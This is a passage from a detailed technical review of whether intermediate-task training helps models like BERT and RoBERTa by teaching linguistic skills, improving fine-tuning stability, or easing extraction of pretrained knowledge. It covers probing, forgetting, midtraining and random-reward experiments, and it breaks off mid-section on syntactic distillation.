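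Some of the smaller gains may involve no learning. On articles and conjunctions, six of the 22 results after an intermediate task are 58.3, exactly 11.1 points above the baseline of 47.2 on both tests. Both scores could arise if 58.3 per cent of the validation sentences had the same label. Three runs that always chose that label would average 58.3. If only one run always chose it and the other two always chose the rarer label, they would average (58.3 + 41.7 + 41.7) / 3 = 47.2. If so, MNLI added 11 points on conjunctions only because all three runs, rather than one, always chose the more common label.

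Kim and colleagues' results also suggest that low scores on these tests can reflect failed training. Each test has between 456 and 584 sentences, about 400 of them for training. The 12-layer BERT, fine-tuned on them, scored 50 per cent on question words and 52 on articles, but 97 on conjunctions. Kim and colleagues took the low scores as signs of weakness in BERT, but a much smaller language model, whose weights they kept frozen, scored 67 and 72 on the same two tests. It seems unlikely that BERT learned less about "who" and "the" from far more computation, and more likely that fine-tuning it on 400 sentences went wrong.

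Failed training can also look like lost knowledge. After intermediate training on QQP, RoBERTa's part-of-speech score fell from 98.1 to 0.7, yet the same model still scored 97.6 at detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, which it could not have done if it had forgotten English grammar. Training on QQP had evidently left the network unable to learn the edge-probing tasks, at least with the training settings used.

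Rescued runs fit the objection from probing. If two of the three baseline runs reached 93 on semantic roles, RoBERTa could already learn to label roles without an intermediate task, and the task made training more likely to succeed. But rescuing runs that failed completely can't explain the gains on the target tasks, which were as high as 5.1 points on RTE and 8.7 on COPA. The baseline averaged 83.5 on RTE, where chance is about 50, so if one of the three runs had been at chance, the other two would have needed perfect scores. On COPA, where the baseline averaged 86.0, they would have needed 104 per cent. The large gains on the skill tests therefore do not explain the gains on the target tasks.

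Chang and Lu say that Pruksachatkun and colleagues looked only at best scores and not at degenerate runs. But each published figure is an average that includes the degenerate runs, so it reflects both.

### Correlations between skills and targets

To find out which skills matter for the targets, Pruksachatkun and colleagues took each pair of a skill test and a target task and asked whether the models that did well on one also did well on the other. They used Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, then, when there are no ties,

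ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. They calculated it over all the intermediate tasks and repetitions, and discarded correlations that were not statistically significant once they had corrected for the number of tests.

They found the following:

- The four small acceptability tests and most of the SentEval tests, including tense and sentence length, were generally uncorrelated with the targets.
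- Among the edge-probing tasks, those closest to meaning, such as coreference, proto-roles and relations, had the highest correlations.
- CoLA was correlated with the targets, and so were three SentEval tests with a common design, in which the model has to detect that someone has altered a sentence. The alteration is a swap of two neighbouring words, a swap of two clauses or the replacement of one word.

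The published averages for the 11 intermediate tasks give a rank correlation of 0.92 between a task's average effect on the targets and its effect on the word-replacement test (Σd² = 18, so ρ = 1 − 108/1,320). The same calculation for the question-word test gives a correlation close to zero. These are rough figures from 11 averages, and they do not replace the study's own run-by-run correlations.

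The weak correlations for grammar are poor evidence that grammar is unimportant for the targets. Most of the SentEval scores barely varied, which makes a correlation hard to detect. Scores on the small acceptability tests varied widely, but mainly because some runs had failed. Failures may also have raised the correlations for the semantic tasks. SocialIQA and QQP damaged both the targets and most of the edge-probing scores, and two such cases out of eleven can produce a correlation even if no particular skill is linked to a particular target.

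Pruksachatkun and colleagues concluded that the correlations were too diffuse to show which skills drive the gains. They nevertheless write in their abstract that target performance correlates strongly with higher-level abilities such as coreference resolution. That correlation holds in their data, but it can't establish that an intermediate task helps by improving those abilities.

### Forgetting

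The three tests that involve altered sentences are also the most similar to masked language modelling, since a model that can predict a word from its context can also detect a word that doesn't belong. Pruksachatkun and colleagues therefore suggested that intermediate training can make RoBERTa forget part of what it learned in pretraining, and that some of the pattern in their results reflects how much each task made it forget.

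The figures support this for the harmful tasks. On the word-replacement test, SocialIQA lowered the score by 4.1 points, CCG by 3.6 and QQP by 2.5, and these three tasks also did the most harm to the target tasks. Cosmos QA, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA changed the score by less than half a point. For two of the three tests, Pruksachatkun and colleagues found that the correlation came almost entirely from differences in how much harm the tasks did.

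But forgetting can't explain why some tasks help. An intermediate task that merely avoided forgetting would leave target scores level with those of the baseline model, which had no intermediate training. Cosmos QA raised them by 2.6 points on average, so it must have had some other effect, whether new skill, easier extraction or easier optimisation. The forgetting hypothesis therefore helps the objection from probing only in part, by supporting the idea that skills from pretraining matter for the targets. It leaves open whether the intermediate tasks add to those skills.

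Pruksachatkun and colleagues proposed continuing masked language modelling during the intermediate training as a remedy. Several of the same researchers tested this that year in *English Intermediate-Task Training Improves Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer Too* (Phang, Calixto and colleagues, 2020), using XLM-R, a version of RoBERTa trained on 100 languages. They fine-tuned it on nine English intermediate tasks, then on English target data where there was any, and tested it in other languages. They worried in particular that so much English would make the model forget the other languages, so in some runs they mixed in masked language modelling on two million sentences from 40 languages.

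Adding masked language modelling reduced both the harm and the benefit of intermediate tasks. The average effect of QQP on the nine targets improved from −1.5 to +5.0, but the effect of HellaSwag fell from +7.0 to +3.1 and that of CommonsenseQA from +6.5 to +2.9. Seven of the nine intermediate tasks did worse with it than without it, and Phang and colleagues concluded that on balance it did not improve transfer. If forgetting were the main problem with intermediate tasks, masked language modelling should have helped more of them. The test is indirect, however, because these targets depend on the model retaining many languages, not only English.

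Most of the improvement for QQP, about 4.9 of the 6.5 points, also came from a single target, recognising names. QQP had lowered that score by 45.4 points because two of the three runs did extremely badly, but with masked language modelling the drop was only 0.9. Phang and colleagues reported the median of three runs, which hides one failure but not two. If the earlier RoBERTa study had used medians, its baseline for semantic roles would probably have been about 93, and the 31-point gain would have disappeared.

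### Predicting fine-tuned scores from frozen probes

Ordinary probes, which keep the model frozen, avoid much of this trouble because no large network has to train successfully on the skill test. *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (2022) examines whether the scores of such probes can predict how well a model will do after fine-tuning. It did not involve intermediate tasks, but it tests the related idea that the linguistic skills a model already has matter for the tasks it learns later.

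The researchers started with five pretrained models of 12 layers each, including RoBERTa. For more variety, they made corrupted copies of four of them by continuing masked language modelling on scrambled Wikipedia text, which brought the total to 25. They probed every layer of every model with seven SentEval tests, including the three with altered sentences, which gave 84 probe scores per model. They also fine-tuned each model on six GLUE tasks and used linear regression to predict the fine-tuned score from the probe scores.

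With only 25 models, a regression can fit its data quite well by accident, even if its inputs are random numbers. The researchers therefore compared their prediction error with the error of a regression on random numbers:

reduction = (error with random numbers − error with probe scores) / error with random numbers.

If random numbers typically missed a model's score by 10 points and probe scores missed it by 4, the reduction would be 60 per cent. Using just three probe scores, chosen separately for each target, they achieved these reductions:

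| Target task | Reduction in error |
|---|---|
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 81% |
| QQP | 77% |
| CoLA | 76% |
| SST-2 | 73% |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 48% |
| RTE | 42% |

RTE, which has gained a lot from intermediate training, was the hardest to predict. When the researchers used a single skill test's scores from all 12 layers instead of the three best scores, five of the seven tests reduced the error on RTE by less than 7 per cent. The test of whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural made the predictions worse than random numbers did.

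The reductions are probably overstated. The researchers tried all 95,284 combinations of three scores out of 84 and reported the best one for each target, but they apparently did no such search with the random numbers. They checked predictions on models left out of the regression, but they also used those checks to choose the three scores.

The range of models also matters. Scrambled text damages a model's handling of word order, which lowers both its probe scores and its scores after fine-tuning, most of all on RTE and MRPC. The probes' predictions therefore partly reflected how badly each model had been corrupted. Similarly, the strongest correlations in the 110-pair study came mostly from harm. Neither result shows that raising an intact model's probe score would raise its score on a target task.

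The choice of probes was unstable too. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 400 examples per class for training and testing the probes, instead of 1,200, the reductions were about as large, but only 2 of the 18 selected probe scores (three for each of six targets) stayed the same. For RTE, the first search picked tests of clause order, tree depth and swapped words, and the second picked tests of tense, whether the subject is singular or plural, and clause order in a different layer. Frozen probes may help developers guess which of several models will fine-tune well, but the selected tests do not reliably show which skills a target task requires.

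## Intermediate tasks with the skill taken out

Another way to test whether a skill matters is to remove it from the intermediate task and see whether target scores still rise. Chang and Lu did this in 2021 with HellaSwag. Pruksachatkun and colleagues had attributed HellaSwag's success as an intermediate task to the commonsense reasoning it requires.

### HellaSwag without the common sense

A HellaSwag question describes the beginning of an everyday event, called the premise, and offers four ways it might continue. In one question, a man has just washed the shampoo out of his hair. The right answer is that he combs and blow-dries it, and one of the wrong answers is that he moves a bucket to the other side of the sink. The premises and right answers come from video captions and the how-to website WikiHow, but a language model wrote the wrong answers. A classifier can therefore do well by recognising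 machine-written text, even if it doesn't know how everyday events usually continue.

To see how much RoBERTa relied on this shortcut, Chang and Lu fine-tuned the 24-layer model on HellaSwag and then deleted the premises from the validation questions. Accuracy fell from 84.8 to 65.0 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the model kept two-thirds of its advantage over guessing without the premises. The other third depended on them, so the model had learned more than the shortcut.

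They then made two new intermediate tasks:

- In premise-free HellaSwag, they deleted the premises from all 40,000 training questions. The model sees four endings and has to pick the one that a person wrote.
- In the Wikipedia task, they cut sentences in half and had GPT-2 write three false endings for each first half. The model has to pick the original ending. They chose Wikipedia because RoBERTa had already read it in pretraining and because it is not a particular source of common sense. This task has 30,000 questions.

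The model trained on ordinary HellaSwag answered 75.3 per cent of the Wikipedia questions correctly with no training on them. So whatever it had learned about telling real endings from generated ones was not specific to everyday events.

### Best and mean scores

The targets included CoLA, RTE, SocialIQA, WiC, MedNLI and WinoGrande. In WiC, the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. MedNLI is an entailment task based on clinical notes, and WinoGrande is a large collection of puzzles like the Winograd pronouns. For each pair of intermediate and target tasks, Chang and Lu ran 36 trials on the target, combining three learning rates, three batch sizes, two warm-up settings and two random seeds. (Warm-up is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate rises from zero.)

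The best of the 36 scores shows how well the model can do, while the mean also reflects how often training fails. Training on ordinary HellaSwag first generally raised the best score and prevented many degenerate runs. The two stripped-down tasks were competitive with it on every target task, including MedNLI and SocialIQA, though neither contains medical or social knowledge.

The gains were not always large. In Chang and Lu's study, training on HellaSwag first raised RoBERTa's score from 85.6 to 88.4 on RTE and from 71.8 to 73.7 on WiC. Pruksachatkun and colleagues had reported a rise from 83.5 to 88.3 on RTE. Chang and Lu's RTE baseline was 2.1 points higher, apparently because they tried more settings. Their better search closed over 40 per cent of the original gap without any intermediate task. The remaining 2.8 points correspond to about eight questions in RTE's small validation set.

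Two other intermediate tasks, CoLA (the grammar task) and a modified HellaSwag, did not work as well. Chang and Lu modified HellaSwag by shuffling the words of the wrong endings, so the model only had to notice which ending was in normal order. The table shows how these tasks changed RoBERTa's mean and best scores. It uses the version of WinoGrande with about 2,500 training examples.

| Intermediate task | MedNLI, mean | MedNLI, best | WiC, mean | WiC, best | WinoGrande, mean | WinoGrande, best |
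|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | +1.3 | +0.2 | +3.9 | −0.3 | −1.6 | −3.8 |
| Shuffled endings | +1.4 | 0.0 | +2.8 | −0.9 | −1.7 | −3.5 |

On MedNLI and WiC, both tasks made training more reliable, but they either lowered the best score or hardly changed it. On WinoGrande, they made training less reliable and lowered the best score. So neither extra training on a labelled task nor training to tell real text from damaged text is enough to raise the best score. Phang and colleagues built a real-or-damaged task in 2018 by swapping words, and it also lowered BERT's score on RTE.

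The unhelpful tasks all depend on grammar or word order, which probes recover well from pretrained models. In the helpful tasks, the wrong answers are mostly fluent, so the model has to reject them for reasons other than fluency. Chang and Lu suggest that the helpful tasks share something general with the targets, while CoLA teaches specific rules. Recognising GPT-2's endings may require a sense of what is plausible, which would itself be a skill.

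### How many examples it takes

WinoGrande comes in several sizes, so Chang and Lu could vary the amount of target data while keeping the task the same. With only 160 training examples and no intermediate task, RoBERTa learned almost nothing, and its training loss stayed about constant. Adding an intermediate task notably raised both the mean and the best score. With about 2,500 and 10,000 examples, the gains in the best score shrank, but the mean still rose substantially, mainly because plain fine-tuning still produced a few degenerate runs.

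They also varied the size of the intermediate task. Training on just 2,000 examples of premise-free HellaSwag noticeably improved results on RTE, WiC and the 2,500-example WinoGrande. They took this as a sign that intermediate training guides the model rather than giving it linguistic knowledge, since so few examples could hardly teach much.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because RTE has only about 2,500 training examples, and they are enough to take RoBERTa from chance to 85 per cent accuracy. Even if 2,000 examples cannot teach a skill from nothing, they might make a skill the model already encodes much easier to extract.

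The amount of intermediate data matters in other experiments. Choshen, Venezian and colleagues (2022), in *Where to start?*, trained RoBERTa on between 50 and 3,200 examples of four intermediate tasks. More examples increased the average gain from MNLI and ANLI, another inference dataset, but worsened the results of training on QQP and MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task. The task's content seems to determine whether the training helps or hurts, and more data strengthens the effect.

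### Stabler fine-tuning as the explanation

If intermediate tasks work by preventing degenerate runs, a better training procedure should produce the same gains on its own. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* provides such a procedure and evidence about why runs fail.

Runs fail because gradients shrink in the lower layers of the 24-layer BERT, so only its top layers keep changing. The training loss stays at the level expected from guessing, as it did for RoBERTa on the smallest WinoGrande training set. The failed models also became worse at predicting hidden words, but replacing roughly the top 10 layers with their pretrained versions often restored this ability. The researchers concluded that failed optimisation causes the forgetting, not the other way round.

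They also tested whether small datasets cause failed runs. When they cut CoLA, MRPC and QNLI to 1,000 examples each and trained for the usual three passes through the data, many more runs failed. When they trained on the same 1,000 examples for as many updates as the full dataset would have needed, only one run failed across all three tasks. The number of updates mattered more than the number of examples. With 160 WinoGrande examples and a batch size of 16, one pass takes only 10 updates. Chang and Lu did not vary the number of passes, so part of the benefit of their intermediate tasks on the smallest WinoGrande might have come simply from training longer.

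The recommended procedure increases the number of passes from 3 to 20 and restores a correction that BERT's original training code had left out. Adam, the standard optimiser, keeps running averages of the gradients, which are unreliable at first. The correction reduces the learning rate α at update t to

α_t = α · √(1 − β₂ᵗ) / (1 − β₁ᵗ),

where β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999 set how quickly the averages forget old gradients. At the tenth update the learning rate is about 15 per cent of its nominal value, and at the hundredth about 31 per cent. Three passes through RTE take some 470 updates, and even then the factor is only 0.61. Without the correction, the model takes much larger steps at the very start, when it is most likely to go wrong.

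The table compares this procedure with training on MNLI first. All scores are for the 24-layer BERT on RTE's validation set. Mixout is an earlier method for making fine-tuning more stable.

| Training | Runs | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25 | 50.9 | 67.5 |
| Mixout | 25 | 65.3 | 74.4 |
| Stabler procedure | 25 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Standard, in the STILTs study | 20 | not reported | 70.0 |
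| MNLI first, in the STILTs study | 20 | not reported | 83.4 |

The more stable procedure raised the mean by 16.4 points but the best score by only 3.6. The best run after MNLI is 12.3 points higher than the best run with the more stable procedure, and 9 points higher than the best with Mixout. The studies used slightly different settings, but that is unlikely to account for gaps this large. Stability can explain much of the rise in mean scores, but it does not explain why the best RTE score is so much higher after MNLI.

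Results for the 12-layer BERT support the same conclusion. The researchers found no instability when they fine-tuned this smaller model, so an intermediate task should have few degenerate runs to prevent. Yet Vu, Wang and colleagues (2020) found in *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks* that an intermediate task could raise the model's accuracy on RTE by 17 points.

The evidence from RoBERTa is less clear. RoBERTa was already more stable than BERT under standard fine-tuning, and it gained less from intermediate tasks. Stability could account for more of the benefit from the stripped-down tasks, but their gains in the best of 36 trials still need another explanation.

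### A bridge from pretraining to classification

Chang and Lu propose that RoBERTa learns to gather a sentence's meaning into the classification marker's vector. They call this "just an unverified hypothesis", but one of their experiments might support it. They tested the intermediate models on WinoGrande and SocialIQA without any target training, which was possible because both use the same multiple-choice format as the stripped-down tasks. The figures are accuracy percentages.

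| Intermediate task | SocialIQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.0 | 52.3 |
| Wikipedia task | 43.2 | 54.3 |
| Premise-free HellaSwag | 44.0 | 56.4 |
| Guessing | 33.3 | 50.0 |

It is more useful to compare these scores with guessing than with "None", because pretrained RoBERTa has no trained output layer for multiple-choice questions and so is bound to score near chance. A model that had only learned to pick out human-written text answered 44 per cent of questions about social situations correctly. Pretraining may have already taught RoBERTa something about social situations, which the new output layer made accessible, or the intermediate task may have taught it to prefer plausible answers. The bridge hypothesis predicts the first explanation, but these scores fit both.

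Choshen and colleagues have more direct evidence that access matters. They took models already fine-tuned on various tasks, froze them and trained only a new output layer on MNLI. Models that scored higher tended to improve results on other tasks more when used as starting points. The correlation was 0.66 across 66 downloaded models and 0.78 across the ones they had trained themselves. Good starting points thus tend to be models from which a simple classifier can easily extract what it needs for entailment. This is what one would expect if easier extraction caused the gains, but a correlation cannot show that it does.

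Developers of larger models now routinely add a stage like this, called midtraining, in which they mix general text with specialised text such as code or mathematics before fine-tuning. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, give the bridge idea a mathematical form. Let θ₀ be the weights at the start of fine-tuning and θ_K the weights after K updates, J_P the model's loss on general text and J_T its loss on the target task. Then

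J_P(θ_K) − J_P(θ₀) ≤ −η Σₖ ⟨∇J_P(θₖ), ∇J_T(θₖ)⟩ + L η (J_T(θ₀) − J_T*),

where η is the learning rate, L measures how sharply J_P curves and J_T* is the lowest possible target loss. The left side is how much general ability the model loses. The sum is large and positive when updates that help the target also help with general text. The last term grows with how far the target loss still has to fall. Midtraining changes only θ₀, and a good choice makes that distance shorter.

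In this account, however, a model that starts closer to the lowest target loss has already learned part of the target task, so it is hard to tell whether the intermediate task acted as a bridge or taught a skill.

Their experiments also suggest that the intermediate data has to be related to the target task. In a model with a billion weights, adding code to the mix lowered the loss on Python code after fine-tuning from 2.174 to 1.888, and adding mathematics lowered the loss on school maths problems from 0.942 to 0.851. Mixes from unrelated fields made hardly any difference, nor did FLAN, a collection of many labelled tasks phrased as instructions. By contrast, Chang and Lu found that their Wikipedia task helped with clinical notes. The two results do not contradict each other, because the studies used different kinds of training and measured different things, but together they give little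 support to the idea that any intermediate stage helps with any target task.

### Whether the match between tasks matters

If an intermediate task teaches a skill, it should help most on targets that need that skill. Vu and colleagues tested this on the 12-layer BERT with 33 tasks, using each as both an intermediate task and a target. They limited some datasets to 1,000 examples. They measured gains relative to the baseline, so a rise from 50 to 60 counts as 20 per cent. This table shows the gain from the best intermediate task of the same type as the target, averaged over the targets.

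| Type of task | All data for both tasks | Only 1,000 target examples | Only 1,000 examples for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 6.3% | 56.9% | 23.7% |
| Question answering | 9.5% | 63.3% | 49.3% |
| Word labelling | 0.5% | 20.9% | 10.2% |

These gains come from the best of several tasks, chosen after the fact, so a user picking a task without knowing the results would gain less. Some of the very large gains with 1,000 examples may also come from a baseline that trained for too few updates. Word labelling, which is mostly grammatical, gained least, which fits the objection from probing because BERT already encodes grammar well without fine-tuning.

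Similarity between the intermediate and target tasks mattered more when target data was scarce. With all the data, MNLI or SNLI was the best intermediate task for seven of the eleven classification targets. With 1,000 target examples, one of them was best for only four, three of which were entailment tasks. HotpotQA was the best intermediate task for WikiHop, and both involve combining several facts to answer a question. These pairings are hard to explain if the intermediate task only makes optimisation easier.

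But some gains had no such explanation. Training on part-of-speech tagging produced large gains on DROP, a question-answering dataset, when target data was scarce. The objection from probing is strongest here, because probes recover parts of speech from pretrained BERT almost perfectly. The task therefore probably helped in some way other than teaching BERT parts of speech. Vu and colleagues concluded that no single factor predicts the gain in every setting.

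Choshen and colleagues found the match less important. They used 22 datasets both as intermediate tasks and as targets for RoBERTa, with five runs of each combination. Only about one intermediate model in six was better than plain RoBERTa. They then tried to predict the gain for intermediate task i and target j from

gain(i, j) = (bᵢ + tⱼ) · t′ⱼ,

where bᵢ is a number for the intermediate task, and tⱼ and t′ⱼ are two numbers for the target. The formula has no term for how well a particular pair fits together. It still reduced the mean squared error to 4.2, compared with 9.6 when they shuffled the gains at random. Good intermediate tasks such as MNLI tend to help many targets, and sensitive targets tend to benefit from many tasks. Inference tasks did help other inference tasks, by 0.63 points on average, but they helped a mixed group of targets by 1.26.

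This result is evidence against the transfer of narrow skills between similar tasks, but not against a broad skill, such as judging what follows from a sentence, that would help with almost any task.

In another experiment, they trained 20 models on MNLI, and all scored between 86.5 and 87.5 per cent on it. After further training on a group of target tasks, the models' average scores ranged from 74.5 to 79 and did not correlate with their MNLI scores. Something other than skill at inference must have made some of them better starting points. The spread in target scores also makes Chang and Lu's comparison less certain. They trained RoBERTa only once on each intermediate task, so some of the differences between HellaSwag and its stripped-down versions might be due to luck.

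### What removing the skill can show

Chang and Lu showed that HellaSwag can raise a target score even after being altered to no longer require the commonsense reasoning that researchers had credited for the gain. That reasoning may still contribute when it is there, because two tasks can raise the same score for different reasons. Chang and Lu did not alter Cosmos QA or MNLI, so their results leave open whether those tasks teach a skill. One test would be to train RoBERTa on premise-free HellaSwag, then on Cosmos QA, and see whether the second task raises the score further.

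Chang and Lu's tasks may still involve some reasoning. Premise-free HellaSwag has no event to continue, but its endings still describe everyday actions. The Wikipedia task has no special commonsense content, but the model can still use the first half of the sentence to judge which ending fits. In both cases a model might learn to recognise text that makes sense. Chang and Lu concede in a footnote that their tasks arguably still include some reasoning, depending on how one defines it, and that whether the tasks are really simple is debatable.

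They ran no probes themselves. The table sets some of the skills in dispute beside the closest tests in the four papers they cited.

| Task | Skill it seems to need | Closest test in the cited papers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA | grammar | edge probes for syntax | strongly encoded |
| WiC | word meaning in context | word senses in ELMo | encoded |
| WinoGrande | pronouns that depend on common sense | edge probe for Winograd pronouns | weak at best |
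| HellaSwag and Cosmos QA | what is plausible, causes and effects | the oLMpics reasoning tasks | success on some, failure on half |
| MNLI and RTE | whether one sentence follows from another | no direct test | unknown |

The probing studies that Chang and Lu cite are good evidence that an intermediate task has little to add on grammar, and CoLA, a grammar task, was indeed a poor intermediate task. But the studies leave plenty of room for models to learn more about inference and common sense, the skills that researchers had credited for the benefits of intermediate tasks. Chang and Lu's case therefore rests much more on their experiments than on the probing studies.

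### Training signals that carry no skill

Later researchers have gone further and removed the correct answers. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, which cites Chang and Lu, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) trained a Llama 3.2 model with 3 billion weights on one dataset at a time, then tested it on others without further training on those. They used LoRA, which trains small added tables of weights and leaves the original weights fixed.

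Training on customer reviews from the shopping site Flipkart raised a language model's accuracy on school maths problems from 9.8 to 14.6 per cent, while training on an arithmetic dataset raised it to only 13.4 per cent. The researchers credit part of such gains to output length and label balance, and part to a better grasp of grammatical cues in word problems, which would be a linguistic skill. They infer this better grasp from which problems the models solved, not from probes.

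They also trained the model on Amazon reviews with deliberately wrong labels, and it did about as well on other tasks as a model trained with the right labels. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because right and wrong labels did similar harm. Both models scored about 16 per cent on Flipkart reviews and 3 to 4 per cent on the maths problems, while the model without this training scored 63.6 and 9.8 per cent. The scores for right labels are also far below those in the paper's main results, and the paper does not explain the difference.

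Reinforcement learning allows a cleaner test. In this kind of training, a model writes answers, each answer gets a reward, and updates make the better-rewarded answers more likely. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, assigned the rewards at random, and proved that such rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. They trained saved versions of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion weights, on artificial school maths problems:

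| Saved version | Accuracy before | Mean gain, random rewards | Mean gain, correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | +4.3 | +79.5 |
| Early in midtraining | 13.5% | +26.8 | not compared here |

Four of the eight runs produced the large gain early in midtraining and ended between 59.0 and 77.5 per cent. Across twelve versions from midtraining, the mean change varied from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points in only three.

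The 26.8 points cannot have come from the rewards, so the model must have had some ability that its score of 13.5 per cent did not reveal. This supports the idea behind the bridge hypothesis, that training can bring out abilities a model already has. But the model could benefit in this way only after midtraining, an intermediate stage that included task-focused data. Mao and colleagues allow that the mechanism may be shallow, such as a better strategy for producing answers. They also found two saved versions that both scored 3.5 per cent before training, but one reached 8.5 per cent and the other 55 per cent in their best runs with correct rewards. A test without training can therefore miss large differences in what a model is ready to learn.

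Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) write in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* that random rewards help only when the prompts come from a narrow field and the model is already likely to answer correctly. On a broad range of prompts, random rewards make the model worse.

Their other experiments used informative rewards to train models to produce a film quotation. When only an exact match earned a reward, a model that already produced the quotation about 3.5 per cent of the time learned to produce it reliably, but one that started at about 0.5 per cent never did. When near misses also earned some reward, training could teach a model behaviour it had almost never shown before. The labels in MNLI and Cosmos QA are also informative, so these tasks might teach a model something new as well as bring out abilities it already has.

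## Training that teaches grammar and meaning directly

HellaSwag and MNLI have no labels for the skills they are supposed to teach, so researchers can only infer what a model learned from them. A more direct test of the objection from probing is to train a model on labelled grammar or sentence structure and check whether its scores on the target task rise. If the objection is right, this training should help when the pretrained model lacks the skill, but not when probes already find it there.

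If such training brings no gain, however, the model may already have the skill, or the target task may not need it. To tell these explanations apart, an experiment needs a comparison model that lacks the skill, or a target task that clearly depends on it.

### Grammar as extra input and as an intermediate task

A chunker splits a sentence into short phrases and labels each one. In "Mary pushed John", the chunks are a noun phrase, a verb phrase and another noun phrase. Swayamdipta, Peters and colleagues (2019), in *Shallow Syntax in Deep Water*, used an automatic chunker to label a corpus of a billion words, and continued pretraining a version of ELMo on it. When this model predicted a word, it received the neighbouring words and the position and label of the nearest completed chunk. In a second experiment, they left ELMo unchanged and gave the chunk labels to the target model as extra input.

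The table shows F1 scores, except for sentiment, which is accuracy.

| Target model uses | Names | Detailed name types | Phrase structure | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pretrained vectors | 88.1 | 78.5 | 88.9 | 51.6 |
| No pretrained vectors, plus chunk labels | 88.6 | 78.9 | 90.8 | 51.1 |
| ELMo | 91.5 | 85.7 | 94.1 | 53.0 |
| ELMo, plus chunk labels | 91.6 | 85.9 | 94.3 | 52.6 |
| ELMo pretrained with chunks | 91.5 | 85.9 | 94.1 | 53.0 |

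The first two rows provide the comparison needed to interpret a lack of gain. Chunk labels added 1.9 points on phrase structure for a model without pretrained vectors, so they contain information useful for this task. With ELMo, they added 0.2. Swayamdipta and colleagues concluded that ELMo's pretraining makes the extra grammatical information largely redundant.

Their probes complicate this a little. A linear probe for chunks reached an F1 of 92.2 on ordinary ELMo and 96.9 on the version pretrained with chunks. Part of that rise is trivial, because the new model receives the chunker's output and the probe can read it back. But the new training closed more than half of the gap between ordinary ELMo and a perfect score, and no target task improved. On seven of the nine other probing tasks, the new model did slightly worse.

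Glavaš and Vulić (2021), in *Is Supervised Syntactic Parsing Beneficial for Language Understanding Tasks?*, made grammar an intermediate task in the ordinary sense. They fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT and RoBERTa on dependency parsing, which means finding and labelling the dependencies in a sentence. In "Mary pushed John", both names depend on "pushed", one as its subject and the other as its object. The new output layer scored every pair of words with

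Y = XWX′ᵀ + B,

where X holds the vectors of the words, X′ holds the same vectors plus the classification marker's vector, which stands for the root of the tree, and W and B are learned. Glavaš and Vulić left out the extra layers that parsers usually have, so that the model had to store the grammar in its own weights. The resulting parsers were about as good as the best of the time. RoBERTa's attached 93.0 per cent of words correctly.

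They then fine-tuned the models on MNLI, SocialIQA and PAWS, where the model decides whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing. They also tested the MNLI models on HANS, a set of inference problems on which models do poorly if they rely on shared words. For example, "The judge by the actor stopped the banker" does not entail "The banker stopped the actor". In the adapter version, they froze the pretrained weights during parsing and trained only small added layers, so that the model could not forget what it had learned in pretraining.

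| Model | Intermediate parsing | PAWS | SocialIQA | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | None | 92.4 | 60.7 | 84.1 | 53.3 |
| BERT | Standard | 91.9 | 58.8 | 84.4 | 56.7 |
| BERT | Adapter | 92.4 | 58.3 | 84.1 | 53.3 |
| RoBERTa | None | 94.7 | 67.2 | 88.4 | 67.4 |
| RoBERTa | Standard | 94.9 | 66.5 | 87.7 | 64.5 |
| RoBERTa | Adapter | 94.7 | 67.3 | 87.9 | 66.3 |

The only gain above 0.3 points is BERT's 3.4 on HANS, the test that depends most on grammar. Glavaš and Vulić suggest that RoBERTa had already learned the same knowledge from its larger pretraining corpus. That would explain why RoBERTa did not gain, but not why it lost 2.9 points, so chance may account for some of both BERT's gain and RoBERTa's loss. The adapter results make forgetting an unlikely reason for the lack of gains.

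All three target tasks have tens of thousands of training examples or more, but intermediate tasks help most when target data is scarce. *What to Pre-Train on?* (2021) trained BERT on various intermediate tasks, including chunking, before smaller targets such as RTE and COPA. Chunking raised the RTE score from 60.9 to 64.7, but the average intermediate task raised it to 67.2, Cosmos QA to 75.2 and the inference dataset ANLI to 77.4. On COPA, chunking lowered the score from 67.0 to 57.1, much as CCG supertagging harmed most targets in the 110-pair study. Chunking did help with another grammar task, labelling dependency relations, raising the score from 76.2 to 79.0.

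These results fit the view that pretrained models gain little from more training in grammar. They also fit Chang and Lu's bridge hypothesis, because chunking trains the vectors of individual words and doesn't use the classification marker's vector. If intermediate tasks help by preparing that vector, grammar tasks would be poor intermediate tasks even for a model that knew no grammar.

Parsing improved transfer across languages in Glavaš and Vulić's experiments, but most of the gain came from seeing more text in the test language. They trained multilingual BERT on parsing in that language, then on English data for the target task. Accuracy rose from 76.4 to 78.7 per cent on Chinese paraphrases and from 52.0 to 57.4 per cent on Turkish questions about cause and effect. When they replaced parsing with masked language modelling on the same sentences, without grammatical labels, accuracy was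 78.6 per cent on the Chinese task and 56.4 per cent on the Turkish one.

### Grammar during pretraining

*Syntactic Structure Distillation Pretraining For Bidirectional Encoders* (Kuncoro, Kong and colleagues, 2020) shows the clearest benefit from teaching grammar. It uses distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's predictions. The teacher was a recurrent neural network grammar, which builds a tree of phrases as it generates a sentence. The researchers trained it on 3.6 million automatically parsed sentences, about 3 per cent of BERT's pretraining text.

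In their example, the hidden word is "chase" in "The dogs by the window chase the cat". A teacher that knows grammar expects a plural verb, because the subject is "dogs" and not "window". But it reads from left to right, so it also favours "bark", which doesn't fit in front of "the cat". Kuncoro and colleagues therefore trained a second teacher that reads from right to left, and combined the two:

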